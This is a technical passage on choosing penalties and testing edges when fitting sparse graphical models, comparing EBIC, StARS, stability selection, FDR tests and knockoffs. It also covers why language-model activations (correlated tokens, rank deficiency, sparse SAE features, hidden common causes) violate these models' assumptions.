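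BIC was best with 40 variables. On the neighbourhood graph it beat even the best λ, because Liu and colleagues fitted the best-λ and StARS graphs to 282 of the 800 samples and the others to all 800. With 100 variables StARS was clearly ahead, although it reported about 208 edges in the hub graph, which has 95, so more than half were false.

This comparison gives little evidence about how StARS performs against EBIC, because Liu and colleagues did not include EBIC. Their BIC formula also uses the likelihood of the shrunken graphical lasso estimates, which favours small penalties and dense graphs. If they had refitted each graph without shrinkage and used the EBIC edge penalty with γ = 0.5, fewer than one unrelated pair would have been expected to pass a single-edge test with 400 samples and 100 variables.

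The simulated edges in the hub graphs were presumably stronger than the text states. The stated strength is 1/21, or about 0.05, which is smaller than the sampling error of a correlation from 200 samples (0.07). StARS found every edge in every repetition, which no method could do with edges that weak.

EBIC and StARS come out differently in the simulations of Nguyen and Basu, who had 300 or 500 samples of 100 or 300 variables. They compared both rules and 5-fold cross-validation with their own method, LARGE, which sets each variable's penalty from an estimate of its unexplained variance. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a random true edge gets a larger estimated entry than a random absent one, with ties counting half. These are the averages over 50 repetitions in the hardest setting, 300 samples of 300 variables:

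| True graph | EBIC | StARS | Cross-validation | LARGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Double chain | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random within three blocks | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Hub | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

A graph with no false edges and a recall of R has an AUROC of (1 + R)/2. An AUROC of 0.83 therefore corresponds to finding two thirds of the true edges, and EBIC's 0.70 on the chain corresponds to finding 40% of them.

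The figure of two thirds reflects the structure of the data, in which the variables form three equal blocks whose precision matrices are scaled by 10, 1 and 0.5. In the chain, neighbours in the first block have a covariance of about 0.04, while unrelated variables in the third block have chance covariances of about 0.14 with 300 samples. Any single λ small enough to include the first block's edges would also add many false edges to the third. StARS and cross-validation seem to have found the edges in the second and third blocks and missed those in the first entirely.

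Standardising the columns would make the three blocks of the chain identical and remove this handicap. The scores correspond to data in the original units, so the chain result mainly shows how much performance suffers without standardising.

LARGE also uses a significance level that may not work for thousands of neurons. It estimates each variable's unexplained variance by adding predictors until an F-test at the 2% level finds no further improvement. Because that level applies to each test separately, about 80 of 4,095 unrelated candidates would pass by chance. LARGE would then probably underestimate the variance and so set the penalty too low.

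In Labouriau's simulations of decomposable graphs with 10 to 30 variables, edges were harder to detect between binary variables than between continuous ones. An edge counted as detectable if its expected improvement in fit exceeded BIC's penalty of log n. With 200 samples, half of the true edges between binary variables were too weak to detect, compared with 9% between continuous ones. With 1,000 samples, 29% and 0% were too weak. Reducing SAE features to on or off may therefore make many edges undetectable when prompts are scarce. When some values were missing in the same simulations, EBIC found 3 to 9 percentage points fewer of the detectable edges than BIC, but reported half as many false ones.

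When the graph has very few nodes, the choice of rule matters less. *An integrated method for clustering and association network inference* (2025) estimates graphs between 3, 5 or 10 clusters of variables, from 50 to 200 samples. BIC and EBIC had similar F1 scores and did better overall than a stability rule, which did much worse when edges had to recur in 90% of subsamples. But ten clusters have only 45 possible edges, so these results are weak evidence about a layer with millions.

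### Fewer samples than variables

Bodinier and colleagues compared EBIC, StARS and stability selection on 1,000 datasets drawn from random graphs with 100 variables and an average of 99 edges, at sample sizes of 200, 100 and 50. The graphical lasso with BIC or EBIC generally performed worst, with a median F1 below 0.6 at every sample size. StARS found the most true edges but also more false ones than stability selection. Its best median F1 was 0.66, with 50 samples. At that size, stability selection with the expected number of false edges capped at 20 reached 0.69 to 0.72, depending on the required selection frequency, and 0.74 when they used their stability score to choose the frequency and λ.

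EBIC selected too many edges here. In one dataset with 200 samples, it found all 99 true edges but also about 140 false ones, a false discovery rate (FDR) of 59%. BIC's FDR was 80%, while calibrated stability selection had an FDR of 19% and a recall of 90%. In the simulations of Nguyen and Basu, by contrast, EBIC missed true edges.

The StARS result at 50 samples also depends on a default in the R package huge. The recommended subsample size would exceed 50, so the package uses 80% of the data for each subsample, as it does whenever n is 144 or less. These subsamples overlap heavily, which makes StARS select a smaller λ.

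Zhang and colleagues went further into the scarce range, with 180 samples of 100, 200 and 400 variables. They used 5-fold cross-validation for eight estimators and included neither EBIC nor StARS. They reported F1 and the share of zero entries, from which recall and FDR follow approximately. One of the eight, the ridge estimator, joins every pair, so its F1 reveals the density of the true graph. For the graphical lasso, this gives:

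| Variables | True edges | Reported edges | Recall | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 925 | 950 | 49% | 53% |
| 200 | 2,190 | 2,570 | 43% | 63% |
| 400 | 4,180 | 7,700 | 43% | 77% |

Even at 400 variables, the reported edges were true about four times as often as randomly chosen pairs would be. But at every size, a reported edge was more likely to be false than true. Changing the estimator helped only somewhat. At 400 variables, the minimax concave penalty, which penalises large entries less, had an FDR of about 59% and a recall of about 33%.

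The true graph in this design was a graphical lasso fit to brain scans, and such a fit contains many small entries. A graph with fewer, stronger edges would be easier to recover. However, the synthetic samples were independent and exactly Gaussian, unlike real activations.

The simulation closest in size to a layer of 4,096 neurons is the 4,000-variable example of Müller and colleagues, which already served to show what subsampling costs. The reported rates imply about 20,000 true edges. From these rates and the number of non-zero entries, one can estimate what each graph contains:

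| Samples used | λ | Recall | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 81% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 99% | 91% |
| 447 (one StARS subsample) | 0.08 | 60% | 98% |
| 447 (one StARS subsample) | 0.05 | 70% | 99% |

With all 2,000 samples, good values of λ exist only in a narrow range. Lowering λ from 0.08 to 0.05 finds most of the missing edges but multiplies the number of false edges by about 80.

The table also shows how much a final fit on all the data improves StARS. At λ = 0.08, the subsample graphs differ too much from one another, so StARS would select a larger λ. Even at that λ, at least 90% of the edges in a subsample graph would be false, but refitting with it on all 2,000 samples should bring the FDR below 13%, with a recall somewhat below 81%. Liu and colleagues scored StARS without this refit, so their results probably understate how well it can perform.

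The real datasets in these papers show how far the rules disagree, but not which one is right. Liu and colleagues had 294 samples of 324 genes, and describe the StARS graph as remarkably simple and the BIC graph as very dense. Bodinier and colleagues had 251 samples of 301 molecular measurements. BIC chose 6,744 edges, or 15% of all pairs, while stability selection chose 601, with the expected number of false edges capped at 150. All but 18 of those 601 were also in the BIC graph. The two methods mostly agreed on the strongest edges, but BIC added many more of the weaker ones.

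### Why EBIC is too sparse in some studies and too dense in others

The strength of the true edges accounts for much of the difference. EBIC leaves out weak edges because they improve the fit too little to offset the penalty for adding them, as happened in the double chain. When samples are scarce, an edge must be stronger to be included.

Strong edges can have the opposite effect, because the improvement in fit from a strong edge can outweigh the penalty for false edges that enter the path before it. In the random graphs of Bodinier and colleagues, two variables with two neighbours each can have a partial correlation of nearly 0.5. With 200 samples, such an edge improves the fit by about 58, while the penalty per edge at γ = 0.5 is 14.5. If the edge enters the path only at a λ that also admits false edges, its improvement offsets its own penalty and that of nearly three false edges, even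 if they don't improve the fit at all. False edges always improve the fit a little, so the real number is higher. Scoring the shrunken estimates instead of refitting makes this worse.

EBIC can select dense graphs on real data too. Nguyen and Basu fitted graphs to 86 brain regions with 1,200 time points per scan, and averaged the estimates from four scans. The averaged graphs from EBIC, StARS and cross-validation each connected more than 80% of the pairs, compared with 31% for LARGE. Averaging inflates these figures, because an edge found in any one scan remains in the average. With 1,200 samples, EBIC at γ = 0.5 also keeps partial correlations as small as 0.12, and many pairs of brain regions may well exceed that.

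### Why StARS looks better in benchmarks than it should in a large layer

At its default threshold, StARS lowers λ until the subsample graphs connect at least about 2.6% of all pairs, as explained in the previous section. The true graphs in the benchmarks happen to have nearly that density. The random graphs of Bodinier and colleagues connect 2% of pairs, and the larger hub graph of Liu and colleagues 1.9%. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 20,000 true edges would have a density of only 0.24%.

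*Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* compares each rule with the best possible choice of the two penalties in its method, and the results show how sensitive StARS is to the threshold β. StARS at its default β of 0.05 did best of the rules, with a median F1 about 9% below that of the best possible choice. Doubling β to 0.10 increased the gap to 29%, which removed nearly all of its advantage over BIC and EBIC, both 31% below. AIC was 81% below. A researcher with activations can't check which β suits the layer.

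StARS can also return too few edges when the graph has many weak ones, as in the hub example of Müller and colleagues.

### When no λ gives a good graph

A rule for choosing λ can only select from the graphs on the path. In the neighbourhood graph with 100 variables, the best λ on a subsample of 200 still gave an FDR of 25% and missed 20% of the true edges, so no rule could have done much better with the same data. StARS came close to the best λ, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.77.

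Bodinier and colleagues also compared stability selection with the graphical lasso along its whole path of λ values. Stability selection gave a better balance of recall and false edges whatever the settings, so the improvement came from combining graphs across subsamples, and a better choice of λ for a single fit would not have matched it. In one example with 50 variables and 100 samples, stability selection kept 56 edges, of which 47 were true. The 9 false edges mostly joined variables that were linked indirectly through other variables. The two missed edges belonged to the central hub, whose many neighbours make each of its partial correlations smaller.

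There are several reasons why a path may contain no good graph:

- The columns have different scales, so that λ is too large for some variables and too small for others.
- Some true edges are weaker than the largest chance correlations.
- Near-duplicate variables violate the incoherence condition, and false edges enter before true ones.

Only the first problem is easy to fix. Weak edges require more samples, and near-duplicates require grouping the variables or changing the estimator.

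Changing the selector can still reduce missed edges while adding false ones. *Entropy Adjusted Graphical Lasso for Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation* (2025) compares 5-fold cross-validation with BIC on several simulated graphs. Cross-validation usually estimated the precision matrix better, but neither method was consistently better at finding the edges. In some cases cross-validation had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of absent edges left out) but the lower Matthews correlation, which penalises false edges more heavily when true edges are rare. A few hundred false edges barely change balanced accuracy when tens of thousands of pairs have no edge.

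### Testing each edge instead of choosing λ

With more samples than variables, a researcher can invert the sample covariance matrix and test every partial correlation. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which limits the probability of even one false edge. *Benchmarking Brain Connectivity Graph Inference* (Chevaux, Fahkar and colleagues, 2025) compared these corrected tests with the cross-validated graphical lasso on 300 simulated matrices with 51 variables. With 100 samples, the graphical lasso performed poorly unless the graph was sparse. The recall of the Bonferroni tests depended on edge strength but not on graph density. Both methods improved with 1,000 samples.

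Conditioning makes dependence much harder to detect when n is close to p. With 100 samples and 51 variables, a plain correlation must reach 0.38 to pass a Bonferroni test at the 5% level, but a partial correlation must reach 0.52, because adjusting for the 49 other variables uses up about half the degrees of freedom. When p reaches n, the partial correlation test can't be computed.

The usual chi-squared approximation also gives p-values that are too small. In one of Labouriau's simulations with 25 samples and five variables, it rejected a true model 14.4% of the time at the 5% level and 4.8% at the 1% level. Exact tests rejected it 5.1% and 1.0% of the time. The relative error grows as the significance level gets smaller, and testing millions of pairs requires a very small level.

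De-biased estimates extend testing to fewer samples than variables. They start from a penalised estimate Ω̂ and subtract an estimate of the bias that the penalty caused:

T = 2Ω̂ − Ω̂SΩ̂

In the three-neuron example with sampling error, at λ = 0.5, this correction changes the partial correlation of A and B from −0.28 to −0.45, close to the true −0.5. The corrected partial correlation of A and C, which have no true edge, is 0.14. In large samples, the error in each entry of T is approximately normal with variance (ω_ii ω_jj + ω_ij²)/n, which gives a p-value for every pair. With 250 samples, 0.14 is about two standard errors from zero, too little to pass a Bonferroni test even for three pairs.

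The normal approximation requires the largest number of neighbours, times log p, to be small compared with √n. For 4,096 neurons with at most 10 neighbours each, the product is 83. With 1,000 samples, √n is only 32, and n would have to be well above 6,900 to meet the requirement. Versions based on the graphical lasso also need its incoherence condition. The simulations in *Statistical inference using debiased group graphical lasso for multiple sparse precision matrices* (2025) use chain and star graphs that satisfy this condition, so they don't show how the p-values behave when near-duplicate neurons break it. The method still requires choosing a penalty, and the paper sets the initial one by EBIC at γ = 0.5.

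Suppose the p-values are valid. The researcher can then control the FDR instead of the probability of any false edge. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all M pairs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/M. It reports those k edges. For 4,096 neurons and 1,000 samples, the approximate cut-offs are:

| Method | Weakest partial correlation reported |
|---|---|
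| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.18 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, if it reports 10,000 edges | 0.12 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli at 10%, if it reports 10,000 edges | 0.14 |
| EBIC at γ = 0.5, single edge | 0.15 |

Chevaux and colleagues point out that Benjamini–Hochberg assumes independent tests or a restricted form of dependence, which connectivity data may not satisfy. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides the level by a further factor, about 16.5 here. Both procedures lower the cut-off when many edges are real, whereas EBIC's penalty per edge stays fixed.

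*Fast and Consistent Structure Learning in Graphical Models via Approximate Cross-Validation* (2026) first chooses λ with a fast approximation to cross-validation, then removes doubtful edges with a correction set to a chosen FDR. With 100 variables and 500 samples, the method's F1 rose and then fell as the permitted FDR increased, because the added false edges began to outnumber the added true ones. Its F1 was among the earliest to peak. EBIC's F1 kept rising, which suggests that its graph contained few false edges for the correction to remove. With 500 variables, EBIC had the higher F1 but needed much more data to find every true edge.

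Stability selection found almost no edges in that study, although it was the best method in the simulations of Bodinier and colleagues. Its results can depend heavily on its settings. With 100 variables and a required frequency of 90%, limiting the expected number of false edges to 20 allows about 280 edges in each half-sample graph, while limiting it to one allows only 63, too few for a graph with 99 true edges.

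Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. For each candidate neighbour, the researcher constructs an artificial column, the knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other candidates but no link to the target neuron once the real candidates are known. The researcher then regresses the target neuron on the real columns and the knockoffs together. A larger coefficient on a real column than on its knockoff is evidence for an edge, and the number of knockoffs with larger coefficients than their real columns estimates the number of false edges.

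The standard knockoff construction for regression needs at least twice as many samples as candidates, or 8,190 for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Another version works with fewer samples but assumes that the joint distribution of the candidates is known. For Gaussian activations, this requires the covariance matrix, which the graph is meant to help estimate. Knockoffs also work poorly for small neighbourhoods. To control the FDR at 10%, the usual rule selects either at least ten neighbours or none. Applied separately to each neuron, it would return nothing for a neuron with five true neighbours unless it also selected at least five false ones.

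## Why one network's activations break the assumptions

EBIC and StARS both treat the activation table as a random sample. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Gaussian graphical model assumes that the rows are independent draws from one multivariate normal distribution. The covariance matrix must also be invertible, and every common cause must have a column in the table, because a missing one creates extra edges. A language model's activations violate all of these assumptions. Some of the violations are easy to fix, but others change what an edge means.

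### Tokens from one document are not separate samples

The tokens of a document share its topic, style and context. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models each activation as a mixture of local information about the current token and high-level information that stays nearly constant through the sequence. A document of 200 tokens therefore provides closer to one independent sample of the high-level information than to 200.

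Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Priors in Time*, where they predicted each activation in two language models from a weighted sum of the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would occur even without any relationship, since 500 random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of an unrelated vector, but the rest reflects real overlap.

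Individual SAE features persist too. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, later hidden states stay unusually well aligned with a feature's direction after it fires. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents, so some of it comes from the document as a whole. How long the alignment lasted varied widely between features.

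The cost can be calculated. The estimated covariance of two neurons averages one product of deviations per row, so what matters is how similar those products are within a document. If every document has m tokens and the products from one document have an average correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 documents of 200 tokens and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 40.8, so 20,000 rows contain as much information as about 490 independent rows. In the table, ρ stays at 0.2 while the design varies.

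| Documents | Tokens per document | Rows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 490 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 499 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 4,167 |

Longer documents hardly help, because 100 documents can never be worth more than 100/0.2 = 500 samples. More documents do help.

EBIC multiplies the improvement in fit by n, so overstating n lets false edges into the graph. With 4,096 neurons, γ = 0.5 and n = 20,000, the penalty is 26.5 per edge, and a partial correlation of about 0.036 is enough to outweigh it. But with only 490 effective samples, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.045. About 42% of unrelated pairs would then exceed the cut-off by chance, producing about 3.5 million false edges. Using 490 for n in both the fit term and the penalty raises the cut-off to 0.21.

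The right n differs from pair to pair. If two neurons are unrelated, ρ is the product of their within-document correlations, so a ρ of 0.2 requires a correlation of about 0.45 for each neuron. If each had only 0.2, ρ would be 0.04 and the effective sample size 2,232. Luo and colleagues found that the slowest features in their new type of SAE carry information about the current subject, so edges between topic-like features probably have the smallest effective sample sizes. To check a given pair, a researcher can average the products within each document. The variance of those 100 averages, divided by 100, estimates the sampling variance of the covariance.

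### Drawing whole documents

StARS and stability selection have the same problem if they draw tokens at random, even though they don't use n in a likelihood. For 20,000 rows, StARS would draw subsamples of 1,414 tokens. Two subsamples share only about 7% of their tokens, but each contains about 14 tokens from every document. If two neurons are correlated by chance in these 100 documents, they will be correlated in nearly every subsample. In the example, two subsamples' estimates for an unrelated pair have a correlation of about 0.76, compared with 0.07 if the rows were independent.

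Stability selection's limit on false edges fails for the same reason. Its proof assumes that disjoint halves of the data are independent, but random halves of the tokens come from the same documents. Drawing whole documents restores independence if the documents are independent of each other. The next table shows the effect for 4,096 unrelated neurons, with an edge between two neurons when their correlation exceeds λ. StARS uses β = 0.05 and a final refit on all the data, and stability selection uses π = 0.9 and a limit of 10 expected false edges.

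| Subsamples | False edges, StARS | False edges, stability selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | about 150,000 | about 3,400 |
| Whole documents, 50 at a time | about 17,000 | fewer than 1 |

Subsampling random tokens would make stability selection exceed its stated limit by a factor of more than 300. StARS performs poorly even with subsamples of whole documents, because averaging the disagreement over 8.4 million neuron pairs makes it too lenient.

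Subsampling documents doesn't add information, and 100 documents is a small sample. The recommended StARS subsample size of 10√n would include all 100, so a researcher has to choose a smaller size, such as 50. Documents can also depend on one another, so pages from the same website, or prompts written from the same template, should go into a subsample together.

Averaging each neuron over each document also gives independent rows, but the graph then mostly shows which neurons are active in the same documents. With 200 roughly independent deviations per document, the covariance of the averages is the covariance between documents plus 1/200 of the covariance within them, so relations between neurons at a single token almost vanish.

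Averaging activations over tokens can also create conditional dependences. *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression* (McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues, 2016) raises this problem for measurements that pool many cells. Sums of independent Gaussian samples keep the conditional independences of the originals, but sums of non-Gaussian samples generally don't. Suppose neuron B takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and neurons A and C are active only when B is 1, apart from independent noise. At a single token, A and C are independent given B. Over two tokens, B can average 1 through two 1s, which make A and C both high, or through a 0 and a 2, which leave both low. The averages of A and C are therefore dependent even given the average of B.

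### More neurons than inputs

Some activation tables have no precision matrix, however many independent documents they contain. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small uses a weight matrix to turn 768 inputs into 3,072 pre-activations, the values it then passes through the activation function GELU. Because the pre-activations are linear functions of 768 inputs, their covariance matrix has rank 768 at most. Their variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 2,304 directions, and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

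Conditional independence gives no useful graph here either. The other 3,070 pre-activations determine the values of any two, so every pair counts as conditionally independent. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (Hourican, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-variable example of this problem, in which two variables are identical. The partial correlation between either of these two and a third variable that depends on them is undefined. A measure of conditional dependence that doesn't assume linear relationships is zero for both, because each makes the other redundant.

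The graphical lasso has a solution for any λ above zero, so software will still return a graph. But there is no true precision matrix for the estimate to approach as the data grow. Nodewise EBIC also fails, because a set of 768 other neurons can reproduce a pre-activation exactly. The EBIC score for a model of that size then falls to minus infinity for any n.

Adding a little noise makes the matrix invertible but doesn't make the graph useful. Suppose every pre-activation gets independent noise of variance ε. As ε shrinks, the partial correlations approach values that depend only on the weight matrix, not on the text, as long as the inputs vary in all 768 dimensions. If the weights were random, nearly every pair of neurons would have a nonzero partial correlation, typically about 0.01 in size.

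GELU restores the missing rank because it is nonlinear, just as x² is linearly independent of x even though x determines it. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured this effect in a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on Python code. They used the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 3,072 if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. After GELU, the median over the 12 layers was 1,002, above the maximum of 768 for a linear function of 768 inputs. The result depends on the architecture, since the median was 240 when layer normalisation was moved to after each block.

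The participation ratio gives little weight to low-variance directions, but the precision matrix gives them the most. A layer with 1,000 directions of variance 1 and 2,072 of variance 0.001 would have a participation ratio of 1,004. Its covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse weights the low-variance directions a thousand times as heavily as the others. Wider layers may make this worse. In models of 70 and 130 million parameters with the usual placement of layer normalisation, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) found that the number of dominant directions grew roughly as the width to the power 0.45 to 0.60. A measure that also counts low-variance directions grew almost in proportion to the width, so doubling the number of neurons adds mostly low-variance directions.

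The neurons also remain deterministic functions of the same 768 inputs, so the values of enough neurons generally determine the rest, though not by a linear formula. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit lasso regressions between components of a model and interpret the residual as linearisation error, since activations contain no random noise. The same interpretation applies to a graph over a complete layer, where a partial correlation measures whether two neurons' errors are correlated after each is linearly predicted from the other neurons. The recovery theorems don't cover this case because they assume noise that is independent of the predictors.

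SAE encoders have the same structure. The SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B compute 16,384 features from 2,304 numbers, so before the nonlinearity they have at most 2,304 independent dimensions. Setting most values to zero raises the rank, but duplicated features can lower it again. Near-duplicates leave the matrix invertible but hide real dependence. Suppose a signal with variance 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with feature A, and features B and D each equal the signal plus independent noise of variance 0.02. A then has a correlation of 0.59 with each of them, but a partial correlation of only 0.07. A test that adjusts for every other feature could easily miss the edges from A to B and D.

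The simplest precaution is to record fewer neurons than the layer has inputs. A few hundred pre-activations from GPT-2 small normally have an invertible covariance matrix, because predicting any one of them exactly would also require unrecorded ones. The graph then depends on which neurons were chosen.

### Zeros, outliers and rare features

When the covariance matrix is invertible, a zero in entry (i, j) of the precision matrix means that the best linear prediction of neuron i from all the others gives no weight to neuron j. This holds for any distribution with finite variances, but if the data aren't Gaussian, the zero doesn't guarantee that the two neurons are conditionally independent.

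For on/off features, whether the zeros in the inverse covariance matrix match the missing edges depends on the graph. *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (2012) proves that they match for binary variables if the true graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops. With loops, false edges can appear. Suppose features B and D are each on half the time, independently. A and C each come on with a probability of 2% if neither B nor D is on, 20% if one is, and 75% if both are. A and C are conditionally independent given B and D, but their partial correlation is 0.06, because a linear adjustment misses the extra effect of B and D together. Collecting more data doesn't remove this false edge, but adding the product of B and D as another column does.

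Outliers cause larger errors. A few coordinates of a language model's hidden states reach values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, often on the first token of a sequence. If two unrelated neurons have a standard deviation of 1 over 1,000 tokens and both reach 30 on one further token, their sample correlation rises to 0.47. That is about three times the correlation needed for an edge under EBIC with 4,096 neurons and γ = 0.5. Leaving out the first token of each sequence is a sensible start.

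When features are rarely active, a single token on which two unrelated features are both active can produce a false edge. The SAEs of Luo and colleagues have 20 active features per token on average, out of 16,384, so a typical feature is active on about 0.12% of tokens, or 24 of 20,000 independent tokens. If two such features, treated as on or off, are both active on just one token, their correlation is 0.040, which exceeds EBIC's cut-off of 0.038 for a table of this size at γ = 0.5. About 2.8% of unrelated pairs would coincide at least once, giving some 3.8 million false edges, where Gaussian theory predicts about 8. Requiring a minimum number of joint activations before a pair can have an edge would remove most of them.

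### Models for non-Gaussian activations

Rank-based methods deal with outliers. They assume a nonparanormal distribution, which *Local and Global Inference for High Dimensional Nonparanormal Graphical Models* (2015) defines as one that becomes jointly Gaussian after some monotonic transformation of each variable. The researcher need not know the transformations. Kendall's τ compares every two tokens and counts how often two neurons change in the same direction, minus how often they change in opposite directions, as a share of all comparisons. The correlation between the transformed neurons is then estimated by

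sin(πτ/2)

and these correlations replace the sample covariances in the graphical lasso. In the outlier example, the extreme token raises τ by about 0.002 and the estimated correlation by 0.003.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2012) prove in *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* that this approach recovers graphs at the same optimal rate as methods for Gaussian data. Their paper *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC* (2012) suggests it as a safe replacement even when the data are Gaussian. It may change little when the departures from normality are mild. For example, Hourican and colleagues got very similar networks from ranks and from ordinary correlations on questionnaire answers. However, the estimated matrix can have negative eigenvalues, in which case qgraph's EBICglasso rejects it.

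The method fails for SAE features because of ties. A monotonic transformation can't spread a large block of identical zeros into a bell curve, and a pair of tokens on which a feature is inactive adds nothing to τ. If two identical features fire on 0.12% of tokens, their activations differ in only about 0.24% of token pairs, so τ is 0.0024 and the formula gives a correlation of 0.004 rather than 1. ReLU neurons have a milder version of the problem.

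Ising models avoid it by reducing each feature to on or off, at the cost of discarding how strongly it fires. The hurdle model of McDavid and colleagues keeps both. They developed it for genes, many of which show no detectable expression in a given cell. Let y be the vector of values and v the vector that records with ones and zeros which of them are non-zero. The log-density is

vᵀGv + vᵀHy − ½yᵀKy − constant

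| Matrix | What a non-zero entry for i and j connects |
|---|---|
| G | whether i is on and whether j is on |
| H | whether i is on and the value of j |
| K | the values of i and j |

Two features are conditionally independent exactly when their entries are zero in all three matrices, which means four numbers per pair because H need not be symmetric. The normalizing constant is a sum over 2^p on/off patterns and is impossible to compute for large p, so McDavid and colleagues fit one feature at a time given the others. A group lasso either sets all of a candidate neighbour's coefficients to zero or keeps them all. In their simulations, the method detected more true edges than existing methods, even when the data departed from the hurdle model. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (2020) builds directed graphs from the same conditional distributions.

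The model suits SAE features, but it treats non-zero values as Gaussian, so strictly positive activations may need a log transformation first. The main difficulty would be too little data, because only tokens on which both features fire give direct information about K, and most pairs have very few such tokens. With scarce samples, a researcher can realistically estimate K only for common or closely related features. For other pairs, they can estimate only whether the features fire together.

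### Common causes outside the table

The current token, its position and the topic of the text influence neurons throughout a layer, but they normally have no columns in the data matrix. When a missing variable influences every neuron, it adds a weak edge between every pair. Position is also one reason the rows come from different distributions. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart changes along the sequence, and that activations occupy more dimensions later in the sequence.

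Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, separate such causes from direct dependence. If the recorded neurons and the hidden causes are jointly Gaussian, the precision matrix of the recorded neurons is exactly

Ω = K − L

Here K (unrelated to the K of the hurdle model) is the precision matrix of the neurons given the hidden causes, and its non-zero off-diagonal entries are the edges the researcher wants. L is the effect of leaving out the hidden causes, and its rank is at most the number of hidden causes. In the earlier example, where each of p neurons equals a shared signal plus private noise, K is the identity matrix, which has no edges, and every entry of L is 1/(p + 1). Every off-diagonal entry of K − L is therefore non-zero, which gives the complete graph.

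The method estimates both parts at once by minimising

−log det(K − L) + tr(S(K − L)) + λ(c Σ|k_ij| + tr L)

where K − L must be positive definite and L may have no negative eigenvalues. The absolute-value penalty makes K sparse, as in the graphical lasso. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, and penalising it sets most of them to zero, so the fit uses few hidden causes. The weight c sets the balance between explaining correlations by edges and explaining them by hidden causes.

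A matrix can be both sparse and low-rank, so the two parts can be told apart only under two conditions. Each neuron must have few neighbours in K, because a densely connected group looks like the effect of a hidden cause. Each hidden cause must also affect most of the neurons, because a cause that affects only three neurons looks like a triangle of edges. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure how concentrated these effects are with a quantity ξ, which is 1 when an effect falls on a single neuron and about √(h/p) when h hidden causes spread as evenly as possible across p neurons. A basic version of their condition holds if ξ times the largest number of non-zero entries in a row of K is below one half. For 4,096 neurons and ten evenly spread causes, ξ is about 0.05, which allows about ten non-zero entries per row.

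Position may satisfy the condition, but many other causes won't. A particular name or phrase activates only a handful of SAE features, so its effect would end up in K as a cluster of edges. This also weakens Yin and colleagues' expectation that the lasso penalty will filter out weak dependencies, including those due to omitted causes. Three neurons that share a hidden signal as strong as each neuron's own noise have partial correlations of 1/3, which no reasonable penalty would remove.

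Sample size is a further obstacle. The guarantee of Chandrasekaran and colleagues needs n of order p even in favourable cases, compared with log p when there are no hidden causes. One version requires n of order d⁴p, where d can be as large as the number of non-zero entries per row. With d = 10 and 4,096 neurons, that is 41 million samples before any constants. They leave open whether a better method could need fewer. Comments published alongside the paper were cautious about its practical value. *Discussion* (2012) reports a small simulation with hidden causes in which the low-rank part might bring no improvement even with as many samples as variables. Another comment, also titled *Discussion* (2012), asks whether the method does nearly as well as the graphical lasso when there are no hidden causes.

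When samples are scarce, it is better to remove known causes directly. The researcher knows every token and its position, so neither has to be treated as a hidden variable. One option is to hold both constant by building prompts that end in the same token at the same position and recording activations only there. Another is to add token identity and position to each neuron's regression as unpenalised predictors, as McDavid and colleagues do with nuisance variables. This works for position but less well for token identity, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and many would appear only once in a table of 20,000 rows.

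To control for topic, the researcher can subtract each neuron's average activation over a document from its activation at each token in that document. This removes any influence that shifts a neuron by a constant amount throughout the document, along with much of the dependence between the document's rows. It also removes any real relation between neurons that appears only in differences between documents, and it can't be used on a table with one row per prompt.

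## Graphs that have been fitted to network activations

No published study appears to have used EBIC or StARS to choose the sparsity of a graph over an artificial network's activations. The closest work fits lasso regressions between SAE features and selects edges by how often they recur or how well they predict. Other researchers draw edges from plain correlations and set their number by convention. Some of the published counts are detailed enough to work out how EBIC and StARS would have behaved on the same data.

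### Nodewise graphs over SAE features

The LessWrong post with 200 activation samples per feature describes a nodewise-lasso graph for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, a Google language model. The nodes are the 131,000 features of one SAE, and the text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The procedure is:

1. Record 200 activation samples per feature on random text.
2. Correlate the features, drop pairs that fail a Benjamini–Hochberg test, and keep the strongest few as each feature's candidate neighbours.
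3. Sweep over λ for each feature and run the lasso on its candidates.
4. Keep an edge only if both features select each other (the AND rule).
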